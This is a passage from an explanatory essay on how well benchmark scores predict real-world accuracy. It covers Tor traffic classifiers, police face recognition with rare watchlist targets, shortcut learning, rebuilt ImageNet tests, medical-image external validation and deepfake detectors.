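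The comparison between methods supports the 2014 view less well. On a standard laboratory dataset, the two best methods had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.964 and 0.950. When the training and test visits came from different countries, their scores fell to 0.046 and 0.009, while the method that had come third in the laboratory scored 0.939. The two that failed rely heavily on timing, which differs between networks, while the third uses only the direction of the data. The laboratory test included unknown pages, so adding unknowns to a test does not by itself ensure that methods keep their ranking when the network changes.

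In a separate test, Shadbeh and colleagues kept the classifiers and thresholds fixed for six months while the pages changed, and the best F1 score fell from 0.972 to 0.754. Tor has begun to split a page's traffic between two routes. When an observer saw only one route, the F1 score of the best method in the Australia-to-Canada test fell from 0.939 to 0.379.

The precision of 0.956 also depends on one visit in eleven being to a listed page. The published figures imply that the classifier raised a false alarm for about 0.34% of other visits. With 1,000 other visits for every listed one, the same classifier at the same threshold would have a precision of about 0.21, so roughly four in five alarms would be false.

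## Rare targets, large watchlists and face recognition

Live face recognition compares every passing face with a police watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. Police who use it face the same problem as an observer of Tor traffic, because almost nobody who walks past is on the list. Two national laboratories have tested the technology and several police forces have published their counts, so the prevalence premise is easier to examine here than almost anywhere else.

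### How many alerts are correct

Let $p$ be the prevalence, the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist. Let $h$ be the hit rate, the share of those people whom the system correctly flags, and $q$ the false-positive rate, the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. A crowd of $n$ people produces $nph$ correct alerts and $n(1-p)q$ false ones, so

$$\text{share of alerts that are correct} = \frac{ph}{ph + (1-p)q}$$

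Wang's precision formula for web traffic has the same form. Realistic values of $h$ and $q$ are available from *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. For a watchlist of 18,000 faces, the laboratory reported a hit rate of 89% and a false alert for about one in 5,700 unlisted passers-by. The table applies those rates to a crowd of 100,000.

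| Listed people in the crowd | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 890 | 17 | 98% |
| 100 | 89 | 18 | 84% |
| 10 | 9 | 18 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 18 | 5% |

Every row assumes the same software and threshold. If half the searches in a test were of people on the watchlist, more than 99.9% of alerts would be correct.

Guidance from the UK's College of Policing suggests a false-positive rate below one in 1,000. A system exactly at that limit would raise 100 false alerts in this crowd, an example that campaigners at Electronic Frontiers Australia have used, according to IT Brief Australia. With ten listed people present, only about 8% of alerts would be correct. Overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, because even a system that never raised an alert would correctly classify 99,990 of the 100,000 people.

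### Why longer lists produce more false matches

Let $f$ be the false match rate, the chance that photographs of two different people score above the threshold. A stranger avoids matching one record with probability $1-f$, and avoids matching all $N$ records in a gallery with probability $(1-f)^N$. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

$$q = 1-(1-f)^N$$

When $Nf$ is small, this is close to $Nf$, so a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts.

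The formula shows why verification scores are a poor guide to searches. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* reports that in NIST's autumn 2026 verification tests, the leading algorithms missed only 0.20% of true matches between mugshots at a false match rate $f$ of one in 100,000. At that rate, a search of 18,000 records would falsely match about 16% of strangers, and a search of 640,000 would falsely match nearly all of them.

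The derivation assumes that every pair of strangers has the same chance of matching and that the comparisons are independent, but neither is true of faces. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of NIST slides, gives false match rates for one algorithm at one threshold. For two men aged 20 to 35, the rate was about one in 24,000 if both were born in Poland and one in 1,550 if both were born in Ghana. Identical twins often match each other, and very small images can score highly against the wrong person.

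When some strangers are more likely than others to match falsely, fewer people match overall than the formula predicts, but the false matches are concentrated on a smaller group. Suppose $f$ averages one in a million and the gallery holds 100,000 records. If all strangers run the same risk, 9.5% of them will match at least one record. If one stranger in a hundred carries all the risk, $f$ is one in 10,000 for each of those people and they will almost certainly match, but the overall rate is 1%.

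The National Physical Laboratory used the $Nf$ approximation to get its published rates. It searched a list of 180,000 images, much longer than police normally use, and scaled the result down to one in 5,700 for a list of 18,000 and one in 57,000 for a list of 1,800. Even with the 180,000-image list, only three of its 401 volunteers triggered false alerts. If we treat three as a random count, the true figure could plausibly be anything from a fifth as high to three times as high. The "one in 57,000" is therefore much less precise than it looks, especially as the volunteers made only about 4,000 walks past the cameras.

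### NIST's tests with millions of faces

NIST runs the best-known test of face searches, the one-to-many part of its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs that it does not share. The test is open-set because only some of the people searched for are in the gallery. NIST measures both the false-negative identification rate, or miss rate, and the false-positive identification rate, which is $q$ in the formulas here.

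For its main comparisons, NIST sets a separate threshold for each algorithm and each test so that the false positive rate is 0.3%, and then reports the miss rate. Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* explains that this stops a developer from reducing misses by accepting more false positives. The ranking is therefore fair, but these are oracle thresholds, set using the test data itself. A buyer who uses one with new cameras and new people has no guarantee of a 0.3% false positive rate, as the cattle study found with its muzzle photographs.

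At a fixed threshold, a larger gallery would produce more false positives. NIST raises the threshold to prevent this, so more matches are missed. The table's middle column comes from the formula, and the right-hand column gives the median miss rates that Biometric Update calculated from the September 2026 results.

| People in the gallery | False positives if the threshold for 640,000 stayed in place | Median miss rate with false positives held at 0.3% |
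|---|---|---|
| 640,000 | 0.3% | 0.61% |
| 3 million | 1.4% | 1.24% |
| 6 million | 2.8% | 2.58% |
| 12 million | 5.5% | 10.34% |

The formula cannot predict the right-hand column, because those figures also depend on how highly true matches score. The jump at 12 million is surprisingly large. Grother suggests that in a mugshot gallery of that size, some "strangers" may score as highly as true matches because NIST's data list one person under two identities, or because a twin or sibling is enrolled. If such cases make up more than three in 1,000 searches, they force the threshold up and many true matches fall below it, as happened with the duplicate identities in the cattle study. Part of the 10.34% may therefore be due to the labels rather than the algorithms.

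The kind of photograph matters even more than the number of people. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* gives results for one Idemia algorithm on several NIST tests.

| Photographs compared | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot, 1.6 million enrolled | 0.05% |
| Visa photograph with border photograph | 0.13% |
| Webcam picture with mugshot | 0.55% |
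| Border photograph with border photograph | 1.21% |
| Visa photograph with kiosk picture | 4.74% |
| Profile view with mugshot | 7.50% |

Idemia could truthfully advertise a hit rate of 99.95% or 92.5%, depending on which test result it cited. It ranked first on mugshots, ninth on kiosk pictures and twenty-sixth on profile views. Results for Panasonic's latest algorithm also varied, with it missing 0.1% of visa-to-border matches and 1.9% of border-to-border ones.

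### The UK laboratory's two tests

The National Physical Laboratory tested software under conditions much closer to police use. For the live test of Corsight's system, volunteers walked through real crowds during five police deployments in London, and the laboratory later ran the software on the video. Hit rates ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus. The volunteers were actors, extras and police cadets, and the organisers asked them not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. People avoiding arrest may be less cooperative, so the hit rate for them could be lower than 89%.

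The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers a different task, searching a database for the person in a still photograph. It reports results for the Cognitec software that British police forces use with the Police National Database. In 3,513 searches for enrolled volunteers among about 180,000 images, the software ranked the right record first 3,510 times (99.91%).

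That figure involves no threshold, so the software would also return a list of candidates for someone who was not in the database. With a threshold of 0.9, it returned no candidates in any of 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, but its hit rate fell to 91.9%, which means misses rose from about one in 1,000 to one in 12.

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers, reaching 9.9% among Black women. Only 60 Black women took part, and a few of them may account for many of the false matches, so the exact figure is uncertain. Even so, a single average would have hidden a serious disparity between groups. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the Home Office and police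 had not told it about the bias earlier.

### What police records count

From June to October 2026, police in Western Australia parked marked vans in 43 locations and compared passing faces with a watchlist. Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* puts the list at about 4,000 people. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports final figures of 1,380,882 faces scanned and 292 alerts, nine of which were wrong. The police divide the nine wrong alerts by the number of faces scanned and get 0.00065%, which they describe as "a high level of system accuracy".

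If we divide by the number of alerts instead, 3.1% were wrong. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reported eight wrong alerts three months into the trial, out of 905,117 faces and 209 alerts. That is 0.0009% of faces and 3.8% of alerts.

Each denominator suits a different question. Someone who is not on the list and walks past a van may want to know the chance of a false alert, and about one in 150,000 is a fair answer. An officer about to stop somebody needs to know how often alerts are wrong, which is about one time in 32. The smaller percentage is a poor measure of accuracy, because a system that never issued an alert would score 0%.

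The trial's deployments at the Perth Royal Show illustrate the effect of prevalence. The cameras there scanned 223,749 faces but raised only 15 alerts, less than a third of the rate per face in the trial's other deployments. If people not on the watchlist triggered false alerts as often at the show as in the whole trial, we would expect one or two of the 15 alerts, or about 10%, to be false. That is three times the share of alerts that were false in the whole trial.

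Neither percentage accounts for wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert. The police immediately deleted the images of everyone who did not trigger one, which protects privacy but means nobody can check for misses. If the hit rate was 89%, as in the London test, the 283 alerts not recorded as wrong imply about 35 misses. If it was 50%, they imply 283 misses. The published totals are consistent with either rate, and the force's "conservative" threshold will have increased misses as well as reducing false alerts. Police could measure the hit rate by adding volunteers to the watchlist and sending them past the cameras.

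Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia argues that the error rate will be known only when the 122 people arrested have been to court, and that it would be 50% if half were not convicted, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). Using arrests as the denominator in this way would give a useful measure of the arrests, but not of recognition, because a court can acquit someone whom the camera identified correctly.

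Essex Police in England published similar counts for 38 deployments. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reports 383,356 match attempts and 61 alerts, one of them wrong, for an accuracy of 99.9997%. A Corsight executive pointed out that the watchlists consisted of suspects from the area. Local lists probably raise the share of correct alerts, because more of the people on them will walk past, but they don't make the software better at recognizing faces. The force later paused its deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

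Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* describes a Home Office trial at the port of Holyhead that scanned about 7,500 faces without a false alert. By the rule of thumb for error-free trials, this supports a false-positive rate of at most one in 2,500. That meets the trial's target of one in 1,000, but it does not show that the rate was as low as that of the system in Western Australia.

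Arrest totals are evidence that face recognition finds wanted people, but they don't show how many it missed or how many of the arrests police would have made without it. Gikay (2026), who opposes bans on the technology, points to more than 900 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police in one year. Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li compared trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice and concluded that none had produced clear evidence of operational benefits, according to Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits*.

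### The Oxford critique and a reply

In *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute object to using laboratory scores to justify deployment. They argue that benchmark photographs are too clean, that the galleries are too small and that the people in them are unlike the public. They contrast advertised accuracies of up to 99.95% with a review of early Metropolitan Police trials, which could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. That figure does not establish how many of the other 34 were wrong.

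NIST's published work partly addresses this. Its searches include people who are not enrolled, so its miss rates already allow for the need to reject strangers. The main dataset in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) has 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. That is about 3,000 times as many people as are on the Western Australian watchlist, so the objection that the dataset is too small carries little weight for face recognition from a police van. Canmetin and colleagues are right, though, that it is small compared with services that search hundreds of millions of faces from the internet.

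Their objection about image quality is more persuasive, and NIST largely agrees with it. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes the low error rates it reports to mostly excellent mugshots, taken of cooperative people with an attendant present. NIST also placed video and human judgement outside the scope of its one-to-many report. Grother writes that a search will succeed "100% of the time", provided that the user has a recent leading algorithm, the database contains a reasonably recent photograph of the person, and the image is unmanipulated and within quality limits. Even then, twins and obstructed faces are exceptions.

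The tests are also improving. NIST scheduled its one-to-many evaluation to reopen on 30 November 2026 with new datasets. Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* reports that the new datasets cover more kinds of camera, more variation in image quality and longer gaps between photographs. This should make test conditions more like those on the street, though NIST has not published the datasets' size or composition.

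How much the demographic objection matters depends on where the system is used. Canmetin and colleagues note that the UK laboratory's volunteers included few people aged 12 to 18 and no younger children. The 2026 Corsight test used the same volunteers, so its 89% figure is weak evidence of how well a camera placed outside a school would perform.

### Wrongful arrests

Some false matches have put people in jail. Canmetin and colleagues describe how Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020 after software misidentified him from a poor surveillance image. AI Incident Database's *Unknown facial recognition technology developers* lists a July 2025 case in which a Tennessee woman reportedly spent nearly six months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, allegedly relied on a face match in a fraud investigation.

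These cases are evidence about how police use matches. Grother distinguishes identification, where the system returns only candidates above a threshold, from investigation, where it returns the closest candidates, however poor, for a person to review. If the culprit is not in the database, every name on an investigative list is wrong. The software is working as configured, and the harm comes when officers treat a lead as an identification. In Western Australia, by contrast, the police commissioner said that each of the nine wrong alerts led to a conversation and none to an arrest.

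We cannot calculate face recognition's error rate from wrongful arrests. The known cases are those that lawyers or journalists uncovered, and some people may never learn that a face search led police to them. The number of searches is usually unknown too, and ten wrongful arrests would be a rate of 1% after 1,000 searches but 0.001% after a million. Even with complete records, the rate would combine the software's mistakes with those of the officers who checked its results. But one well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that human review always catches a false match.

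### Agreement among matchers instead of a threshold

An investigator usually does not know whether the person in a photograph is enrolled, and a way to tell would prevent some of these mistakes. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) propose one that does not use a score threshold. They run the search with ten matchers, all copies of one face recognition network trained from different random starting points. If all ten rank the same person first, the method treats the person in the photograph as enrolled. Otherwise it rejects the search. The rationale is that every matcher should rank an enrolled person first, while different matchers should rank different lookalikes first for someone who is not enrolled.

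The researchers tested the method on mugshots of Black men, degrading the search photographs by blurring them or shrinking them to as little as 14 by 14 pixels. They compared the method with a fixed threshold set on clear photographs and an oracle threshold reset for each condition. The table gives their results for a gallery of 12,926 men with two photographs each. Each cell gives the share of enrolled men accepted, then the share of strangers rejected.

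| Search photograph | Ten matchers agree | Oracle threshold | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original quality | 100% / 93.9% | 99.8% / 99.8% | 99.8% / 99.8% |
| 18 by 18 pixels | 84.2% / 96.7% | 89.5% / 89.2% | 33.0% / 100% |
| 14 by 14 pixels | 33.0% / 98.4% | 64.4% / 65.1% | 0.9% / 100% |

The fixed threshold was almost perfect on clear photographs but rejected nearly every enrolled man on the worst ones. Agreement did much better on those without any adjustment. Its average of the two error rates was about the same as the oracle's, but it missed more enrolled men and accepted far fewer strangers.

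That average gives enrolled people and strangers equal weight, but real searches rarely involve the two in equal numbers. If one search in ten were for an enrolled person, about 70% of the searches that the agreement method accepts with the worst photographs would be for enrolled people, compared with 17% for the oracle threshold. With clear photographs, the figures would be about 65% for agreement and 98% for either threshold. The agreement method accepts 6% of strangers on clear photographs, so it would be useless for scanning crowds, where the suggested limit is one in 1,000. It is more promising for poor images from an investigation.

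Pangelinan and colleagues also report that when the method accepts a search, it returns the right person 97% to 100% of the time. This figure must cover only searches for enrolled men, because accepting a search for someone who is not enrolled always produces a wrong identification. An investigator who does not know whether the suspect is enrolled should expect a lower figure.

The artificial blurring also doesn't reproduce the awkward angles and covered faces of real surveillance pictures. The ten matchers share a design and training data. The effect of gallery size is still unclear. On clear photographs, the method rejected 91.7% of strangers with 2,500 people enrolled and 93.9% with 12,500, probably because a larger gallery contains more lookalikes, so the matchers are more likely to return different people. With millions enrolled, however, a stranger may have one lookalike so close that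 all ten matchers return the same wrong person.

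## Same labels under changed conditions

The conditions premise failed for the Idemia algorithm when it had to match profile views with mugshots, and for the Bangla network when it was run on another collection of photographs with the same 38 labels. A profile view hides half the face, so some loss of accuracy is expected. But accuracy can also collapse on pictures that people find easy, because the system relies on something other than the object it is meant to recognize.

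### Cues that work only in the dataset

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a dataset in which cows stand on grass and camels on sand. A model can score well on it by using only the ground to classify each image, but it will then label any animal on grass a cow.

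The same thing can happen with a hospital's scanner. Suppose a developer tests two pneumonia-detection programs on 1,000 chest X-rays from Hospital A, half of them from patients with pneumonia. Staff there use a portable scanner, which leaves a faint mark in the corner of the image, for patients too ill to get up. They used it for 450 of the 500 patients with pneumonia and only 50 of the 500 without. One program labels an image "pneumonia" whenever it detects the mark. The other uses the appearance of the lungs and is right 85% of the time with either scanner. Hospital B also has 500 patients with pneumonia and 500 without, but it uses the portable scanner for half of each group.

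| | Accuracy at Hospital A | Accuracy at Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Program that reads the mark | 90% | 50% |
| Program that reads the lungs | 85% | 85% |

The other premises can all hold here. The test patients are new, every image has a label on the list, and pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals. The program that does no better than a coin toss at Hospital B still scores higher on the test at Hospital A.

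A program that could use both the mark and the lungs would do no better at Hospital A than one that used only the mark. If the two kinds of error are independent, the mark is right and the lungs are misleading in 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5% of the hospital's images, while the reverse is true in 0.10 × 0.85 = 8.5%. The best policy there is therefore to follow the mark whenever the two disagree. Training rewards a low error rate, so it pushes a program towards ignoring the lungs.

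*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which shape determines the label and colour is only correlated with it. Colour agreed with the label in 98% of training examples, and a model trained in the ordinary way was nearly 99% accurate on those examples. Its accuracy fell to 14% when the researchers reversed the link between colour and label. A model that used only shape stayed near 85% throughout. A model that used only colour would have scored 2% after the reversal, so the ordinarily trained model had learned something about shape too.

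A developer may therefore see the score rise as the model gets worse. In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025), researchers trained a system to detect buses and trucks, and varied how strongly colour was linked to category. Raising the strength of that link from 0.75 to 0.9 increased accuracy on trucks by 4.2%, but lowered the score for trucks on an unbiased test by 21%. Large vision-language models also rely on misleading cues. The best model tested scored 37.9% on the benchmark of such cues in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025).

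The developer could have found the problem using only Hospital A's images. In 100 of the 1,000 test images, the mark points to the wrong answer, and the program that reads the mark gets all 100 wrong. Measuring accuracy separately for images with and without a misleading mark would reveal this, but only if somebody suspects the scanner and has enough images with misleading marks. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested several methods for correcting shortcuts. In all but one of its datasets, each rare combination of cue and label had only two examples. The corrected models scored much better in validation than in the final test, probably in part because a model can easily get two images right by luck.

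### The rebuilt ImageNet test

Hospital B differs from Hospital A in an obvious way, but in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a new test set that matched the original. They collected candidate pictures from a similar period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied ImageNet's pictures. Online workers saw grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given class, and at least ten workers judged each picture. The grids also contained some original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could choose new pictures that workers selected about as often as the old ones. They chose ten for each of the 1,000 classes.

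Every model did worse on the new pictures, by the 11 to 14 points mentioned earlier. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The order hardly changed. AlexNet stayed in 64th place, while the previous leader slipped to third, in a virtual tie with the new one. A straight line predicts the new scores well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

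With 10,000 pictures, chance could move a score by only about one point. Another possible cause was overfitting to the test, since researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the same pictures. But each point gained on the old test went with 1.1 points on the new one, and the gains on the new test should have been smaller if overfitting were the main cause. Recht and colleagues couldn't exclude a penalty that affected all models equally, but they concluded that the new pictures were probably just slightly harder.

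They supported this by building two more tests from the same pool of candidates.

| How they chose the pictures | Average share of workers who selected a picture | Average change from original accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original pictures | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

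In the last row, accuracy rose. The source, labels and models were the same as in the other rows, but nearly every worker had recognized these pictures as examples of their class. The choice of pictures changed average accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the gap between the best and worst neural networks developed after AlexNet. It is therefore hard to give a single accuracy for an ImageNet model, even for ordinary photographs from one website.

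In the first row, workers selected the original pictures 71% of the time, slightly less often than the matched new ones, yet the models were far more accurate on the originals. How often people select a picture therefore can't fully explain how difficult it is for a model.

In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt compared ImageNet with a version assembled by searching captions, without anyone looking at the pictures. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on this version. Their explanation is that people who choose pictures by eye favour stereotypical ones, which makes ImageNet simpler than the real world.

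### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked how far the regular pattern in the ImageNet result extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, including old-fashioned ones with no neural network, and compared each model's accuracy under its original conditions with its accuracy under changed ones. In many cases the results lay close to a line of the form

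$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) \approx b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) + c$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Its inverse, the probit, stretches the ends of the scale, so the step from 98% to 99% is larger on the probit scale than the step from 50% to 51%. The numbers $b$ and $c$ depend on the change of conditions. If $b$ is 1 and $c$ is −0.4, a model with 95% accuracy falls to 89%, and one with 80% falls to 67%.

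The table gives some of the fits. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the new accuracies (on the probit scale) that the line accounts for.

| Original conditions | Changed conditions | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
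| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Recht and colleagues had offered a simple model of why such lines appear. Give each picture a difficulty $\tau$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and give model $j$ a skill $s_j$. Suppose the model labels the picture correctly with probability $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$. Averaging over all the pictures gives

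$$\text{acc}_j = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

On the probit scale, accuracy is then a linear function of skill in any test. Two tests with different difficulties therefore give accuracies that lie on a line when plotted against each other. If the tests have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, then

$$b = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad c = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

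Harder pictures raise $\mu_2$ and push the line down. The slope is always positive, so the better model stays better.

The key assumption is that each model has a single level of skill that applies under all conditions. Shortcuts violate this assumption. The program that reads the scanner's mark is more skilful than its rival at Hospital A and less skilful at Hospital B, so a single number cannot describe its skill at both.

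### Choosing between systems by their scores

If the linear relationship holds, a buyer can still pick the system with the highest test score without being able to predict any system's accuracy in use. Hardt goes further in the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calling model rankings, rather than the scores themselves, the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

The strongest evidence that model rankings carry over to new data comes from ImageNot, a dataset built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) chose 1,000 classes that do not occur in ImageNet and gathered 1,000 web images for each by caption alone, so many labels are wrong. They trained nine network designs from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each. Accuracies ranged from roughly 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in the same order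 on both datasets, and each design's relative improvement over earlier ones was similar.

Salaudeen and Hardt trained each design on the new dataset before testing it. ImageNot is therefore evidence about which design to train, but a buyer usually gets a model that is already trained and wants to know how well it will perform on unfamiliar pictures. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending their result to other uses of benchmarks.

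Even a design chosen for its higher score on one dataset does not always score higher on another. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, took 19 models trained on ImageNet and trained each one further on six practical tasks. Among models above 70% on ImageNet, a gain of ten points on ImageNet went with a gain of about 2.9 points on images of proteins in cells and 1.1 on images of animals from camera traps. The gain was half a point or less on the other four tasks (diabetic eye disease, melanoma, cassava leaf disease and satellite images).

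Fang and colleagues used the winning entries in public competitions to check whether these tasks left room for improvement. For diabetic eye disease, the winning entry scored 0.936 on a scale of agreement with clinicians. Fang and colleagues raised a modest network, ResNet-50, to 0.896 by using larger images, more training data and more varied copies of that data. The deeper ResNet-152, trained the same way, reached 0.890. There was room to improve, but switching to a design that does better on ImageNet did not help.

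In an earlier study that Kornblith worked on, better ImageNet models did bring consistent gains on 12 other datasets. All 12 came from the web, as did ImageNot. The ImageNot result is therefore compatible with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that ImageNet is a good guide to performance on other web pictures but a poorer one for images from clinics and fields. A hospital choosing a program should give little weight to an ImageNet ranking and much more to a ranking on X-rays.

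### Models tested at a new hospital

Rankings of models on medical images can also fail to hold at a new hospital. In medicine, external validation means testing a model on patients from somewhere that supplied none of its training data. Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope images of breast cancer tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to decide whether a small patch contains tumour. Miller and colleagues trained a range of models on images from some of the hospitals and tested them on images from another. Models that scored 95% on new patches from the training hospitals scored from about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, to 95% on patches from the new one.

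The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph the tissue. Some models lost no accuracy despite this difference. Strong data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, greatly reduced the spread, so it probably helps a model ignore such differences. But neither augmentation nor averaging each model's results over ten training runs removed the spread entirely. The 95% score did not predict which models would stay accurate.

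Some of the variation may come from the test set itself. Patches from one slide look alike, so thousands of them can have a much smaller effective sample size, as with photographs of the same six signers. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by filling a test set with near-copies of a few pictures, and the results varied more.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that a strong overall correlation between accuracy on familiar and new data can hide failures. They trained 1,800 models to tell chest X-rays with a medical finding from those without, using four public collections, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all these images, accuracy on the familiar collections and accuracy on the new one had a correlation of 0.86. They then searched for a subset of the new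 images on which the relationship reversed, and found one with 55,000 images, 77% of the total. The correlation there was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on the familiar collections tended to be less accurate on this subset.

A model can have a better average while giving less reliable answers on most of the images. If it loses one point on 77% of the images, it needs to gain only a little over three points on the remaining 23% to raise the average. Patients with disorders of the lining around the lungs were among those for whom the better models did worse. The proportion of images with no finding was almost the same in the subset as in the whole collection (39% and 38%), so a change in prevalence does not explain the reversal.

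A fair objection to this method is that a search for a negative correlation will tend to find one. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another, and in one check the two groups came from entirely different families of networks. The correlation was still negative. It stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero for the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal.

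Such subsets varied greatly in size. In a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest clear reversal covered only 6% of the test images. Salaudeen and colleagues first described the line as "often" an artifact of pooling different images, but in the conference version they wrote that it "can be" one, which fits these results better. A hospital whose patients resembled the whole collection would still do well to choose the model with the best score, but a clinic that specialized in lung disease might not.

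Vision-language models, which had no special training for the task, did not show the reversal. Their correlation on the selected X-rays was 0.94. Salaudeen and colleagues don't take this as evidence of robustness, because the X-rays are public and the models may already have trained on them.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* why lines are so common in published tests. A change of conditions exposes a shortcut only if it makes the cue misleading. Cows in a different country will still mostly stand on grass, so a model that relies on the ground to recognize cows will still pass. Most of the leading datasets they examined show a strong line, which suggests that the shortcuts still worked under the new conditions. To build better tests, they recommend looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic,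 which can suddenly change which cues go with which labels.

A cue that keeps working across hospitals and countries is a good one for average accuracy. But it points to the wrong answer for a minority of patients, and those patients can't be identified from the average accuracy.

All of these hospital tests used stored images. A prospective study, in which a program analyzes new patients' images as they arrive, would also capture later scanner changes and how staff respond to the program's results.

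### Deepfakes that circulated online

Detectors of deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI, face conditions that change faster than any hospital's. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of material that people flagged as suspicious during 2024, mostly through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used by journalists and later by the public. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. A team of seven labelled the items real or fake by tracing their sources and looking for signs of manipulation, and left out any they couldn't settle.

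Chandra and colleagues ran nine openly available detectors on this material. They then trained each detector further on 60% of the material and tested it on the other 40%. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Original test data | Circulated material | Circulated material, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN (video) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
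| Styleflow (video) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| AASIST (audio) | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 (audio) | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 (audio) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| UFD (image) | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE (image) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| NPR (image) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Chandra and colleagues summarize the losses as 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the scores in the table give about 41% for video. These percentages understate the problem, because a detector whose score falls by 50%, from 1.00 to 0.50, is no better than guessing. Of the nine detectors, only GenConViT did much better than that.

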